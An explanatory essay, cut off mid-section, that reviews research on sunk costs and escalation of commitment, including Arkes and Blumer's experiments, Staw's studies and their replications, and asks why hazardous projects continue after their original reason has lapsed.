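# Escalation of commitment and "technically sweet" problems: why hazardous projects are hard to abandon

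## Continuing a project after its reason has gone

Psychologists and management scholars use "escalation of commitment" to mean persisting with a course of action, or putting more into it, after evidence suggests it is a mistake. Most of the research concerns business decisions. The problem is more serious when a group continues dangerous work after its stated reason for starting has gone. The standard example is the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. Many scientists joined it because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, and the programme continued after that fear had gone, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

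Such a project might continue for several reasons. The group has already spent money and years on it. Its leaders approved the project, and stopping can look like an admission that they chose badly. The organisation has hired people and made promises. The researchers may also find the problem too absorbing, or "technically sweet", to put down. That phrase comes from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Any explanation of this kind first has to rule out the possibility that finishing was the right choice.

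### Sunk costs, escalation and lapsed reasons

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, explain it with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for twelve dollars. A blizzard sets in. The winner decides that the game isn't worth an afternoon in the snow, but the friend wants to go because otherwise he will have wasted his money. The twelve dollars are gone either way, so the only choice left is whether to sit in the snow.

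The friend shows what Arkes and Blumer call the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue with something once one has invested in it. Their real example is the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an American canal project whose funding came before Congress in 1981. One senator argued that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer concede that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but they find it telling that the senators chose this argument over others.

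Escalation of commitment overlaps with the sunk-cost effect, but a leader can also escalate for reasons that have little to do with past spending, such as to avoid looking inconsistent. Research on escalation began with Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist who circulated a working paper on it at the University of Illinois in 1974. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, argues that bad results may lead people to commit more to an investment, although they would ordinarily be expected to reverse the decision. He had 240 business students play a manager making investments, and varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and how that decision had turned out. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, explains that someone who has suffered a setback can often recoup the loss by committing more to the same course, so each setback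 gives them a reason to raise the stake. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat the 1976 experiment, one with a mixed result and one that failed.

Scholars define escalation of commitment differently. In the encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman limit the term to cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, since putting more into a failing investment is sometimes the best choice. Under their definition, escalation is always an error, and nobody can apply the label without first showing the error. The wider definition, persisting after evidence has turned against the project, leaves open whether continuing was a mistake. It suits historical cases better, because people usually dispute whether those involved were wrong to go on.

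A lapsed reason is one that was sincere when the work began but no longer holds. The threat that prompted the work may have disappeared, or somebody else may have met the need more cheaply. A pretext cannot lapse in this sense, because a group that never believed its stated reason loses nothing when that reason fails. A project whose original reason has lapsed may still have others, since large projects pick up new purposes as they go, and some of these may be good.

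### The forward-looking comparison

Economists' advice about sunk costs comes down to a comparison that looks only forward. A group should continue only if

> remaining benefit − remaining cost − expected harm > value of stopping

Past spending does not count in the decision to continue. Expected harm is the harm still to come, weighted by its probability. In a hazardous project, meaning one whose success or failure could seriously hurt people who did not choose it, expected harm must include harm to those people. The value of stopping is what the group gains by ending the work, such as equipment it can sell or people it can move to a better project.

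Suppose a project will cost 100 in total, carries an expected harm of 10 and promises a benefit of 130. Stopping is worth 0 and starting is worth 20, so the group starts. By the time it has spent 80, the reason for the work has weakened. The table shows two possible drops in the benefit. Its last row shows what a new group would face if it began the same project from nothing for the smaller benefit.

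| Situation | Benefit | Cost still to pay | Expected harm | Worth of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 130 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 spent, benefit falls to 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 | −15 |
| 80 spent, benefit falls to 35 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Starting afresh for a benefit of 35 | 35 | 100 | 10 | −75 |

Before the start, the benefit had to exceed 110 to justify the project. With 80 spent, it has to exceed only 30. If the benefit falls to 15, the group should stop, despite the 80 it has already spent. If it falls to 35, the group should finish, even though nobody would begin the project for 35. A benefit between 30 and 110 justifies finishing the project but not starting it. So a critic who tells the group "you would never have begun this for the reason you now give" may be right without having shown that it should stop.

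Past spending matters here only because it reduced the remaining cost to 20. If the group had wasted money and spent 800 instead of 80, with the same 20 left to pay, every figure in the middle two rows would be the same.

Biologists faced the same confusion in the 1970s. Robert Trivers had argued that a parent short of food will favour the older of two offspring because it has already invested more in that one. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied that the older one is the better choice because it needs less further investment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay sceptical of much of the sunk-cost literature, retells the exchange. It also quotes a parallel point by the management scholars Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf, that whether it makes sense to continue after a setback depends on the project's stage and the size of the setback. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*,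 Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a simulation that produces the spending pattern usually called escalation without any decision error.

Researchers can get this wrong too. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, gave 482 people, most of them with some project experience, a scenario about a company that had planned to spend $25 million for a return of 30 per cent. The expected final cost had since risen to $33.5 million. Different groups learned this at different points, the earliest after $5 million had been spent and the latest after $27.5 million. Of the 482, 308 (64 per cent) chose to continue. Meyer treats them as persisting with a project that was "clearly failing", on the grounds that its total cost would exceed its return.

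Over its whole life, the project will lose money, because a 30 per cent return on $25 million gives $32.5 million, $1 million less than the final cost. But that cost includes money already spent. In the latest scenario, finishing would take another $6 million and bring in the whole $32.5 million, while stopping would free that $6 million and salvage another $14 million. The company would have to earn more than 60 per cent on the freed $20 million to do as well as by finishing. In the earliest scenario, stopping would free $31 million, so any other project with a return above about 5 per cent would be better than finishing. On the scenario's figures, then, many of those who continued late were probably right. Their stated reasons may still have been poor, and Meyer finds that they expected benefits for which the scenario gave no evidence.

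A group spends money on a hazardous project gradually, but the harm often comes only when the project is completed or used. In the example, the group has spent 80 of the 100 in costs, while all of the expected harm is still to come. At the start, harm made up 10 of the 110 that the benefit had to exceed. Late in the project it makes up 10 of 30, so counting it can change the decision. With a benefit of 25, a group that ignores the harm to outsiders values finishing at 5 and goes ahead, while a group that counts it gets −5 and stops.

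The danger may also grow while the benefit stays the same. Before the start, with a benefit of 130, an expected harm above 30 would have ruled the project out. Once the group has spent 80, the harm has to exceed 110 to do so. This follows from the same logic that let the weak reason through, and it is a strong argument for examining the hazard closely before most of the money is spent.

Some philosophers doubt that past harm should be ignored in the way that money already spent should be. Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, imagines someone who judged at the outset that a worthy goal justified a certain amount of harm and no more. Suppose the limit was 50 innocent deaths, and the person has caused 40 and gained nothing, but can now reach the goal by causing 30 more. If only future deaths count, the person may go on, because 30 is under the limit, but the total would then be 70, more than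 the person would have accepted at the start. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, sorts the replies into four camps, which he calls Quota, Prospect, Addition and Discount. The Prospect view considers only what is still to come, and the Quota view treats the original limit as a budget that past harm uses up.

The forward-looking comparison does not settle this dispute, which matters most in a war already under way. When a group is building a weapon or a risky technology that no one has used yet, most of the harm is still to come, and the two views mostly agree. They diverge once tests or accidents have hurt people.

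### Failing projects and successful projects with a lapsed reason

Nearly all the evidence on escalation comes from projects that are performing badly. Kelly and Milkman write that the risk arises when a decision maker has committed resources and then "experiences disappointing results". Their field examples are bank loans that have gone bad, stock analysts whose forecasts were inaccurate, and basketball teams that keep playing expensive draft picks who perform poorly. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, list large projects that scholars have studied as cases of escalation, including the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York, the Sydney Opera House and Denver's international airport, all notorious for delay and overspending.

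A hazardous project can be on schedule and passing its tests even though its purpose has gone or its danger has turned out larger than anyone thought. Findings about failing projects may still apply to such a project, but each one needs checking, because several of the proposed causes of escalation depend on the failure itself.

Self-justification is one of these. On the account that Kelly and Milkman summarise, poor results threaten people's belief in their own competence, and they invest more to prove that the original choice was sound. A device that works is no reproach to the competence of its designers. They might feel a need to justify having built it at all, but that is a different need, and Staw's experiment did not test it. Loss aversion has a similar gap. The theory is that people who are behind take risks to get back to even, and a team that has met every milestone does not obviously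 feel behind. (It might, if it comes to see the years as wasted once the purpose has gone. Whether people do see it that way is an empirical question.)

The wish to finish should carry over better to projects that have lost their reason but are not failing. Kelly and Milkman describe goal substitution, in which finishing gradually replaces the project's original purpose as the end comes near. This does not depend on the project failing, and success may even strengthen it by making the end visible. There is also some evidence that past investment affects moral judgements. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) reports a sunk-cost bias in such judgements across two preregistered experiments with 1,592 participants, but presents it as an extension of a tendency to persist with endeavours that will obviously fail.

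Kelly and Milkman advise handing the decision about further resources to someone who did not make the original one. That helps when an executive is defending an old mistake. It may not help when a project is going well but the reason for it has gone, because a newcomer finds a capable team, a falling remaining cost and good results, and may see no mistake to correct. Their advice to remind decision makers often of the investment's goals fits this case much better, provided that somebody also checks whether the goals still make sense.

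## The pull of money and effort already spent

The senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway may have cited the money already spent only because they expected the argument to be well received. Testing whether past spending changes what people do requires comparing people who have spent different amounts but are otherwise in the same position. Arkes and Blumer ran ten such experiments. Nine were questionnaires for students, and later researchers reused one of these, about an unfinished aircraft. The tenth involved real customers at a theatre.

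### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

The customers were the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for Ohio University's 1982–83 theatre season. Once a customer had asked for a ticket, the seller charged the normal $15, $2 less, or $7 less, in an order the researchers had randomised beforehand. The seller explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people buying as couples, since partners who had paid different prices would still decide together whether to go. Colour-coded stubs let the researchers count how many tickets each group used over the ten plays.

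| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used per buyer, first five plays | Tickets used per buyer, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

All three groups held the same tickets, so they should have gone equally often if they were thinking only about the evenings ahead. In the first half of the season, the full-price buyers went more often than the other two groups.

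The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got t values of 1.79 and 1.83. A two-tailed test would have required about 2.0. In their overall analysis, attendance differed significantly only between halves of the season, not between prices. Attendance also didn't rise steadily with the amount spent. Over the whole season, people who had paid $13 used slightly fewer tickets than people who had paid $8. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price may have made the plays seem better. Describing the discounts as a promotion probably weakened that impression, though a promotion can also suggest that a show isn't selling.

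The aircraft question produced a much bigger difference. Respondents imagined that they were the president of an airline company that had committed $10 million to building a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling such a plane, which was much faster and far more economical than theirs. Of 48 people, 41 (85 per cent) said the president should spend the last 10 per cent of the research funds to finish. A separate group read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on developing such a plane, with the same rival already on the market. Only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) agreed.

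Arkes and Blumer saw no obvious economic reason to finish the plane, and they attributed the gap to the money already spent. They worried that a plane costing only $1 million might sound shoddy, so they repeated the second version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the repeated version required ten times as much new money as finishing the old project. Neither version offered the first group's choice, which was to get a $10 million plane for one more million. Considering only future costs and returns, that could be a reasonable purchase if anybody would still buy the slower plane at a low enough price.

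Respondents told that the plane was 90 percent complete also had more evidence that it could be built than those considering an employee's new idea. When Arkes and Blumer asked new respondents to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average was 41 out of 100 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the new proposal. Arkes and Blumer call the higher estimate inflated, and say they cannot tell whether it leads people to continue or results from their decision to continue.

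### Why a loss makes another gamble attractive

Arkes and Blumer, following Thaler, explain the effect with prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. On this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the position they started from. They show loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Each further dollar, won or lost, also matters less to them than the one before. A simple value function with these features, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is

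> value = √x for a gain of x, and −2√x for a loss of x

Suppose a gamble wins 100 with probability p and otherwise loses 100. For someone who has lost nothing so far, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −20. They will accept only if 10p is greater than 20(1 − p), so p must be above two-thirds.

Suppose the same gamble is offered to someone who has already lost 100 and still measures from where they began. If they walk away, they stay at −100, which is worth −20. If they win, they are back at zero. If they lose, they are at −200, which is worth −28.3 rather than −40, because the second hundred hurts less than the first. They will accept whenever 28.3(1 − p) is less than 20, so p, the chance of winning, only has to be above 0.29. At p = 0.3, they take the gamble even though it loses 40 on average.

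Loss aversion, a common explanation for this, is only part of the reason. It explains why the first person is so cautious. The second person cannot end up with a gain, so the double weight on losses applies to every outcome and cancels out. This person would want at least even odds if the curve were a straight line, but accepts worse odds because the curve flattens as losses grow. For the airline president, losing a tenth million hurts less than a sixth as much as losing the first.

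Arkes and Blumer add that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Cancelling the plane makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope, however remote, of recovering the money.

All of this depends on the point from which the person measures gains and losses. Somebody who has written off the lost 100 is back at the start, and will again want odds better than two to one. Thaler's theory of mental accounting offers a reason why people find it hard to write off losses. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) explain that a buyer opens a mental account when they pay for something and closes it when they get the benefit. Closing it without the benefit means closing it at a loss, which is painful.

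Thaler's blizzard story shows how this works. Suppose that watching the game is worth 9.8 on the scale above, and that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $24, which is worth −9.8. The man with the free ticket doesn't mind whether he goes or stays at home. His friend has already lost $12 on his ticket. If he stays at home, he ends at −6.9. If he goes, the snow brings his loss to $36, worth −12, but the game adds 9.8, so he ends at −2.2 and prefers to go. Because the snow comes on top of the $12 loss, it lowers his total by only 5.1, compared with 9.8 for the man with the free ticket.

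### Not wanting to appear wasteful

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behaviour well but didn't explain why people find it so hard to accept a certain loss. They proposed that stopping means admitting the earlier money was wasted. To test this, they asked people to imagine having two identical television dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5. A friend has cancelled, both dinners are hot, and one has to be thrown away. Twenty-one people would eat the $5 dinner and two the $3 dinner, but 66 had no preference. So some people wanted to avoid waste even when nothing else was at stake, but most didn't show this desire. The people who chose the $5 dinner were no worse off, because the dinners were the same.

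In another experiment, the desire got in the way of a good purchase. Respondents imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000, either on delivery trucks or on a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a computerised press for $10,000 that was 50 per cent faster than their own and cost about half as much to run. Of those who had bought trucks, 77 per cent (49 of 64) took the offer, compared with 53 per cent (43 of 81) of those who had bought a press. Gambling to recover a loss doesn't explain the difference, since the first press worked well. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, as a firm with a brand-new press has less need of another, but several people also mentioned the expense, writing that they already had a good, expensive press.

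The desire to avoid waste could also affect a team whose device works but whose reason for building it has gone. Arkes and Blumer did not test such a case, and their dinner question is very different from a decision about a weapon, but the desire to avoid waste in that question doesn't depend on anything being wrong with the food.

### Money spent or work nearly finished

The aircraft question has a more basic flaw than its prices. In the version where the president has already spent the money, the plane is also 90 per cent complete, and neither is true in the other version. Nobody can tell from the answers whether people wanted to continue because they had spent so much or because they were so close to finishing.

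In most real projects, spending and progress rise together, so separating them takes an experiment that forces them apart. For a project with a budget of $10 million, it would need all four of these situations:

| | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 million spent** | Just begun | Nearly finished, far under budget |
| **$9 million spent** | Barely begun, money nearly gone | The aircraft question |

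If past spending drives the decision, people in the bottom row should be more willing to continue than people in the top row, in every column. If nearness to completion drives it, willingness should differ between columns instead. Comparing only the top left with the bottom right, as Arkes and Blumer in effect did, would show a large difference in either case. Meyer's scenario also raised spending and progress together, so his experiment cannot separate their effects either.

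Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied sunk cost and degree of completion independently in two experiments. They concluded that completion may dominate any effect of sunk costs. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They report "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and no sign of the typical sunk-cost effect. Boehne and Paese (2000), who tested the completion hypothesis, noted that these results put in doubt the psychological mechanisms that researchers had proposed for the sunk-cost effect. Those mechanisms would not explain the behavior if people continue because a project is nearly finished.

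Wanting to finish a project is not necessarily a mistake, because the remaining cost is usually lower near the end. To show a true completion effect, an experimenter has to keep the remaining cost and the reward the same and change only how near the goal appears to be.

A project can seem closer to completion than it is. Wang, in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, describes the "90% complete syndrome" in software, where managers easily believe that most of the work is done because nobody can see the product. Jensen, Conlon and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Completion*, link nearness to completion, across three studies, with a greater willingness to conceal bad news about a project. In a hazardous project, outsiders would then get the least reliable information just before the danger arrives.

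The distinction also affects what might help people stop. Telling a laboratory director that the money is gone whether or not the project continues addresses the pull of past spending, but it won't sway someone who isn't thinking about the money and just wants to see the project finished.

### How well the effect holds up

Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger in scenarios about information technology. The results varied more than sampling error could explain. Roth and colleagues pooled 100 effect sizes from work between 1976 and 2013 and found a moderate average effect of 0.496 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. With an effect of that size, a random person from the high-spending group would lean more towards continuing than a random person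 from the low-spending group about 64 per cent of the time.

Roth and colleagues distinguish utilisation decisions, about whether to use something already fully paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from progress decisions, about whether to pay more to complete something, such as the aircraft. The average effect was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. In utilisation decisions the pull weakened as time passed after the payment, which fits the theatre result, but in progress decisions it was stronger when a long time had passed. A hazardous project is a series of progress decisions, so the pull to continue it may not weaken over the years.

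Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 unseen studies with no effect to bring their average effect down to 0.2. Unpublished null results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they could still have exaggerated it. The results also vary enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. Roth and colleagues also warn that they measured net effects, which can include the influence of other factors, especially in progress decisions, so Conlon and Garland's objection applies to the pooled figure too.

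The sunk cost effect shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when people have to act instead of answering a question. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) built a computer game in which players dig for treasure on islands and pay to sail between them. If sunk costs mattered, players should have stayed longer on islands that had been expensive to reach. Across eleven variations, the researchers found a "surprisingly small" effect, and their attempts to strengthen its psychological causes hardly changed it. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had players decide whether to put more money into a project they had already started, and the usual bias did not appear. Baliga and Ely found the opposite bias in their baseline experiment. The usual bias appeared only when they limited what participants could remember.

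Field experiments have mostly found that paying more for something does not lead people to use it more. This was the result in studies of water purification, mosquito nets and student tutorials, though a study of school uniforms in Ecuador is an exception. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who list these studies, suspect that the results are partly due to the experiments varying the price through discounts. On their model, a buyer who already expects to gain from a purchase has no loss to recover, so a discount does not change how much they use the product. Only a price high enough to leave the buyer with a loss should increase use.

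They tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan beforehand. They sold 1,806 people online a ticket to a paid counting task at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Buyers knew the possible prices in advance but learned their own only after buying, so they could not infer anything about the task from the price. The highest price was set to leave a typical player with a loss. People played for 13.8 minutes on average, and raising the price by $2 added 1.1 minutes. This effect was 0.09 standard deviations, less than a fifth of Roth and colleagues' average. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (a one-sided p of 0.054), though some of their additional analyses crossed it.

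In a second preregistered study, researchers varied how long viewers had to watch an advertisement before a YouTube video. Longer waits had no overall effect on how much people watched, partly because more people left before the video began. Requiring a larger investment at the start can therefore put people off instead of making them more likely to continue.

A newer study supports the effect, using effort instead of money. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) had people solve difficult sums to advance imaginary projects, each with a stated chance of success. Some projects needed a second sum, and participants could then continue or give up. In the laboratory, with 36 people, a typical person accepted an average project about 75 per cent of the time before doing any work on it, and about 93 per cent of the time after solving one sum for it, by the fitted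 model's estimate. In an online repeat with 89 people, the figures were about 62 and 93 per cent.

Part of that large difference may come from the design. Only people who had accepted the first sum were offered the second, so the 93 per cent covers only people who were already willing to work at that moment. The statistical model allows for some people being keener than others, but not for changes in one person's keenness over time. The better test compares people who had done a hard first sum with people who had done an easy one. In that comparison, a hard first sum made people more likely to continue only when the next sum was hard too. Bogdanov and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate effort from time. They also found, in an exploratory analysis they call preliminary, that earlier effort had more influence on people who enjoy thinking hard, as most scientists do.

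The results of behavioural experiments still don't match those of questionnaires well. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint reporting two further preregistered experiments, calls the behavioural evidence "limited and inconsistent" compared with the survey evidence. Past investment probably does influence people's decisions, but more weakly and less reliably than the 85 and 17 per cent in the aircraft question suggest.

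In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, sunk costs also made people more willing to go ahead with a futile and immoral action. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller effect when continuing would hurt other people. Both findings could be true if harm weakens the effect without removing it.

### What students' answers can show about a laboratory director

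In a real laboratory, past spending, career concerns and loyalty to staff all act together. In a questionnaire, unlike in a historical case, the researcher decides who reads about the earlier spending, so a difference between the groups must come from what they read. A student imagining a radar-proof plane has no career to protect and no staff to let down, yet the earlier investment still changes the answer.

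The answers don't show how strong the pull is on an experienced director. Roth and colleagues found smaller sunk-cost effects among non-students in progress decisions and among older people in utilisation decisions. The influence of expertise is harder to judge, because they describe one study in which people familiar with the kind of decision showed no sunk-cost effect and another in which bank employees did. Across all the studies, familiarity with economics made no reliable difference.

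Arkes and Blumer got a similar result with a question about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, where people expected to enjoy the more expensive trip less. About a third of economics students chose the more expensive trip, although they had covered sunk costs in class that term. So did about a third of psychology students, whether or not they had taken economics.

A director's situation also differs from that of the student, who decides once, on undisputed facts, about a product that a rival has already beaten. A director decides repeatedly, on facts that colleagues dispute, and can ask for more evidence before choosing. The money isn't the director's own, though that may matter less than one would expect. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, reported in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) found that people also stick with a choice because somebody else has already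 paid for it.

The experiments also do not cover people who deliberately use sunk costs to make a project hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the work. He may have been counting on a bias, but the plan would also work on unbiased officials, because each plant would by then be much cheaper to finish.

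The hardest step is applying group results to one person. Seventeen per cent of respondents would have started the aircraft with nothing spent, so some of the 85 per cent who wanted to finish it would presumably have wanted to anyway, and their answers don't show which ones. Evidence about a particular director has to come from elsewhere, such as whether the director mentioned the money and years already spent when arguing to go on, or whether people who joined late were as keen as the founders. If Olivola is right, the second test is weaker, because the newcomers may also have been influenced by what the founders had spent.

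## Personal responsibility and organisational commitment

Someone who started a project has a personal stake in it beyond the money already spent. They argued for it, perhaps against colleagues, and stopping may look like admitting that the colleagues were right. Staw designed his 1976 experiment to separate this stake from other reasons for investing more.

### Two divisions and two decisions

Staw's 240 business students read about a fictitious company, Adams and Smith, whose profits were falling. It had two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. Some of the students played a senior finance executive in 1967 and had to give $10 million of extra research money to a single division, whichever they thought would earn more in future. They then saw the results for the next five years, up to 1972. For some, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had declined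 further, and for others it was the reverse. They could then divide another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

The rest of the students made only the 1972 decision. They read that an earlier executive had chosen a division in 1967, and they too saw either good or bad results. Staw had the students who made the first choice themselves write their names on each page and briefly explain their choice, to strengthen their sense of responsibility.

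In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) studied 119 students who had made the first decision themselves. Those whose division had then done badly gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money, about $13 million, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0 per cent, about $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the first decision favoured a failing division less.

Staw needed the students who had inherited the decision because there is an innocent reason to put money into a failing division, which is that it seems to need the money most. That reason applies just as much to a newcomer. The evidence for a personal motive is therefore the difference between two gaps:

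> (share after bad results − share after good results, if responsible) − (the same gap, if not responsible)

For the responsible students, the gap was 18.8 percentage points. Had the newcomers shown the same gap, responsibility would have explained none of it.

Both groups of responsible students gave most of the money to the weaker division, which suggests that the innocent reason mattered a good deal. Students with good results gave 46 per cent to their own division and 54 per cent to the other, weaker one. Students with bad results gave 64.8 per cent to their own division, which was the weaker one. An even split, plus 9.4 points for the weaker division and 5.4 points for one's own choice, reproduces both figures exactly. This simple model assumes that loyalty to one's own choice is equally strong after good and bad results, which contradicts Staw's theory.

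### Self-justification and its rivals

Staw's explanation was self-justification. A second, larger investment might still make the first one succeed and so show that the student who chose it was right, but a student who inherited the decision has no need to justify it.

Staw inferred this motive from how the students divided the money. Conlon and Parks (1987), in *Information Requests in the Context of Escalation*, looked for it in the information that people requested. They gave 72 MBA students a computer version of the case and let them ask for files, which the researchers had already sorted by whether they concerned the past or the future. Someone who needs to justify an old decision should ask for more files about the past. According to Armstrong and colleagues, students who had suffered a loss were more concerned with explaining the result than students who had succeeded. That fits self-justification,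 but someone planning the next investment would also want to know why the last one had failed.

Prospect theory offers a rival explanation, since a student with a failing division might recover the loss by putting more money into it. But the newcomers saw the same losses, so prospect theory needs an extra assumption to explain why responsibility matters. Perhaps people who made the first decision measure gains and losses from 1967, when the $10 million was still unspent, while newcomers measure them from the position they find. If so, the responsible students might have felt no need to defend themselves. Davis and Bobko (1986) gave people a public-sector version of the task, and describing the situation negatively changed how they allocated the money. Prospect theory predicts such an effect, but negative wording may also make a failure more embarrassing.

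Managers may also persist because it is in their interest. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, even if that is bad for the firm. Such a manager also compares future consequences, but those for their own career. This differs from self-justification because a manager who wants to protect their record can know that the project should stop.

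Armstrong and colleagues also object that nobody could tell from Staw's materials which division was the better investment. The case gave no expected return on further investment, and research money can take more than five years to pay off. Staw's participants invested differently depending on how the first choice had turned out and whether they had made it themselves, but this doesn't show that any of them invested badly.

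### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) reports in its abstract no escalation in the condition where Staw had found the most, in which students were responsible for an earlier decision that had turned out badly. The 96 participants gave the failing division 46 per cent of the money, compared with 64.8 per cent in Staw's experiment. Participants who tended to dwell on threats, and those who thought that outcomes depend mostly on luck or other people, cut the failing division's share. Those with the opposite traits split the money about evenly.

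Armstrong and colleagues expected to find escalation when they ran Staw's task with marketing decisions. Staw gave them his original materials, and they kept his sales and profit figures but moved the dates forward by 14 years and replaced research with advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Some read that the results covered five years and others five quarters, to check whether people stayed with a failing division only because they thought it needed more time.

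| Decision and participants | Share to own first choice after bad results | Share to own first choice after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Research, Staw's original students | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, yearly results, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, yearly results, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarterly results, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, yearly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
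| Advertising, quarterly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, yearly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarterly results, New Zealand undergraduates | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people gave more to their first choice after good results than after bad ones, the opposite of what Staw found. In the two that matched his finding, the difference could easily have been chance. Averaged over the seven, people gave their first choice 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. They slightly favoured their first choice, and the results made little difference. Because Armstrong and colleagues left out the newcomers, their experiments cannot show what responsibility added.

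Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's text in Polish to 425 people, some of whom had not made the first choice. They kept 365 after removing those who had answered suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants invested somewhat more in a division that was doing well. Whether they had made the first choice had no detectable effect, either alone or in combination with the division's results (p = 0.83 and p = 0.70). Białek and his colleagues call the preference for the successful division consistent with Staw, but Staw's responsible students invested more, on average, in the failing one.

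They also dropped the step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing. They argue that his hypothesis never mentions this step, and that writing an explanation also improves people's memory of the case. But if people escalate to justify themselves, writing a justification could well trigger the escalation. Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation and still found no escalation, so the omission probably doesn't fully explain the Polish result.

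In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered test of Staw's result and found partial support for it. They also failed to reproduce the finding of a 2007 experiment that personal responsibility and the prospect of regret increased escalation.

Other researchers have found the effect in simulated managerial decisions and in personnel decisions, and in Germany but not in China. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, didn't find it when people from a single organisation made decisions about selling expenses. They suspected that the decision was too familiar to the participants. If so, the effect may be weaker among experienced directors than among students.

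The evidence linking escalation to past spending is broader than the evidence linking it to personal responsibility. A 2012 review of more than 160 escalation studies found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Responsibility for the first decision probably matters for some people in some settings, but the experiments give little reason to assume that it is why a particular director continues a project.

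This effect may also fade with time. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people escalated at first but stopped as the bad news continued. If the effect does fade, something else must sustain a project that runs for twenty years despite repeated bad news.

### Whether continuing means acting or doing nothing

The students in Staw's study could support a failing division only by actively giving it money. In many real projects, the money keeps coming unless somebody stops it. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested whether this difference affects escalation.

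They started from an earlier finding about regret. Two football coaches lose a match, one after changing his team and one after leaving it alone. Most people (78 per cent) think the coach who made changes will feel worse, but only 31 per cent think so if both teams had also lost their previous match. After a bad result, people expect somebody to act, and doing nothing becomes the more regretted choice.

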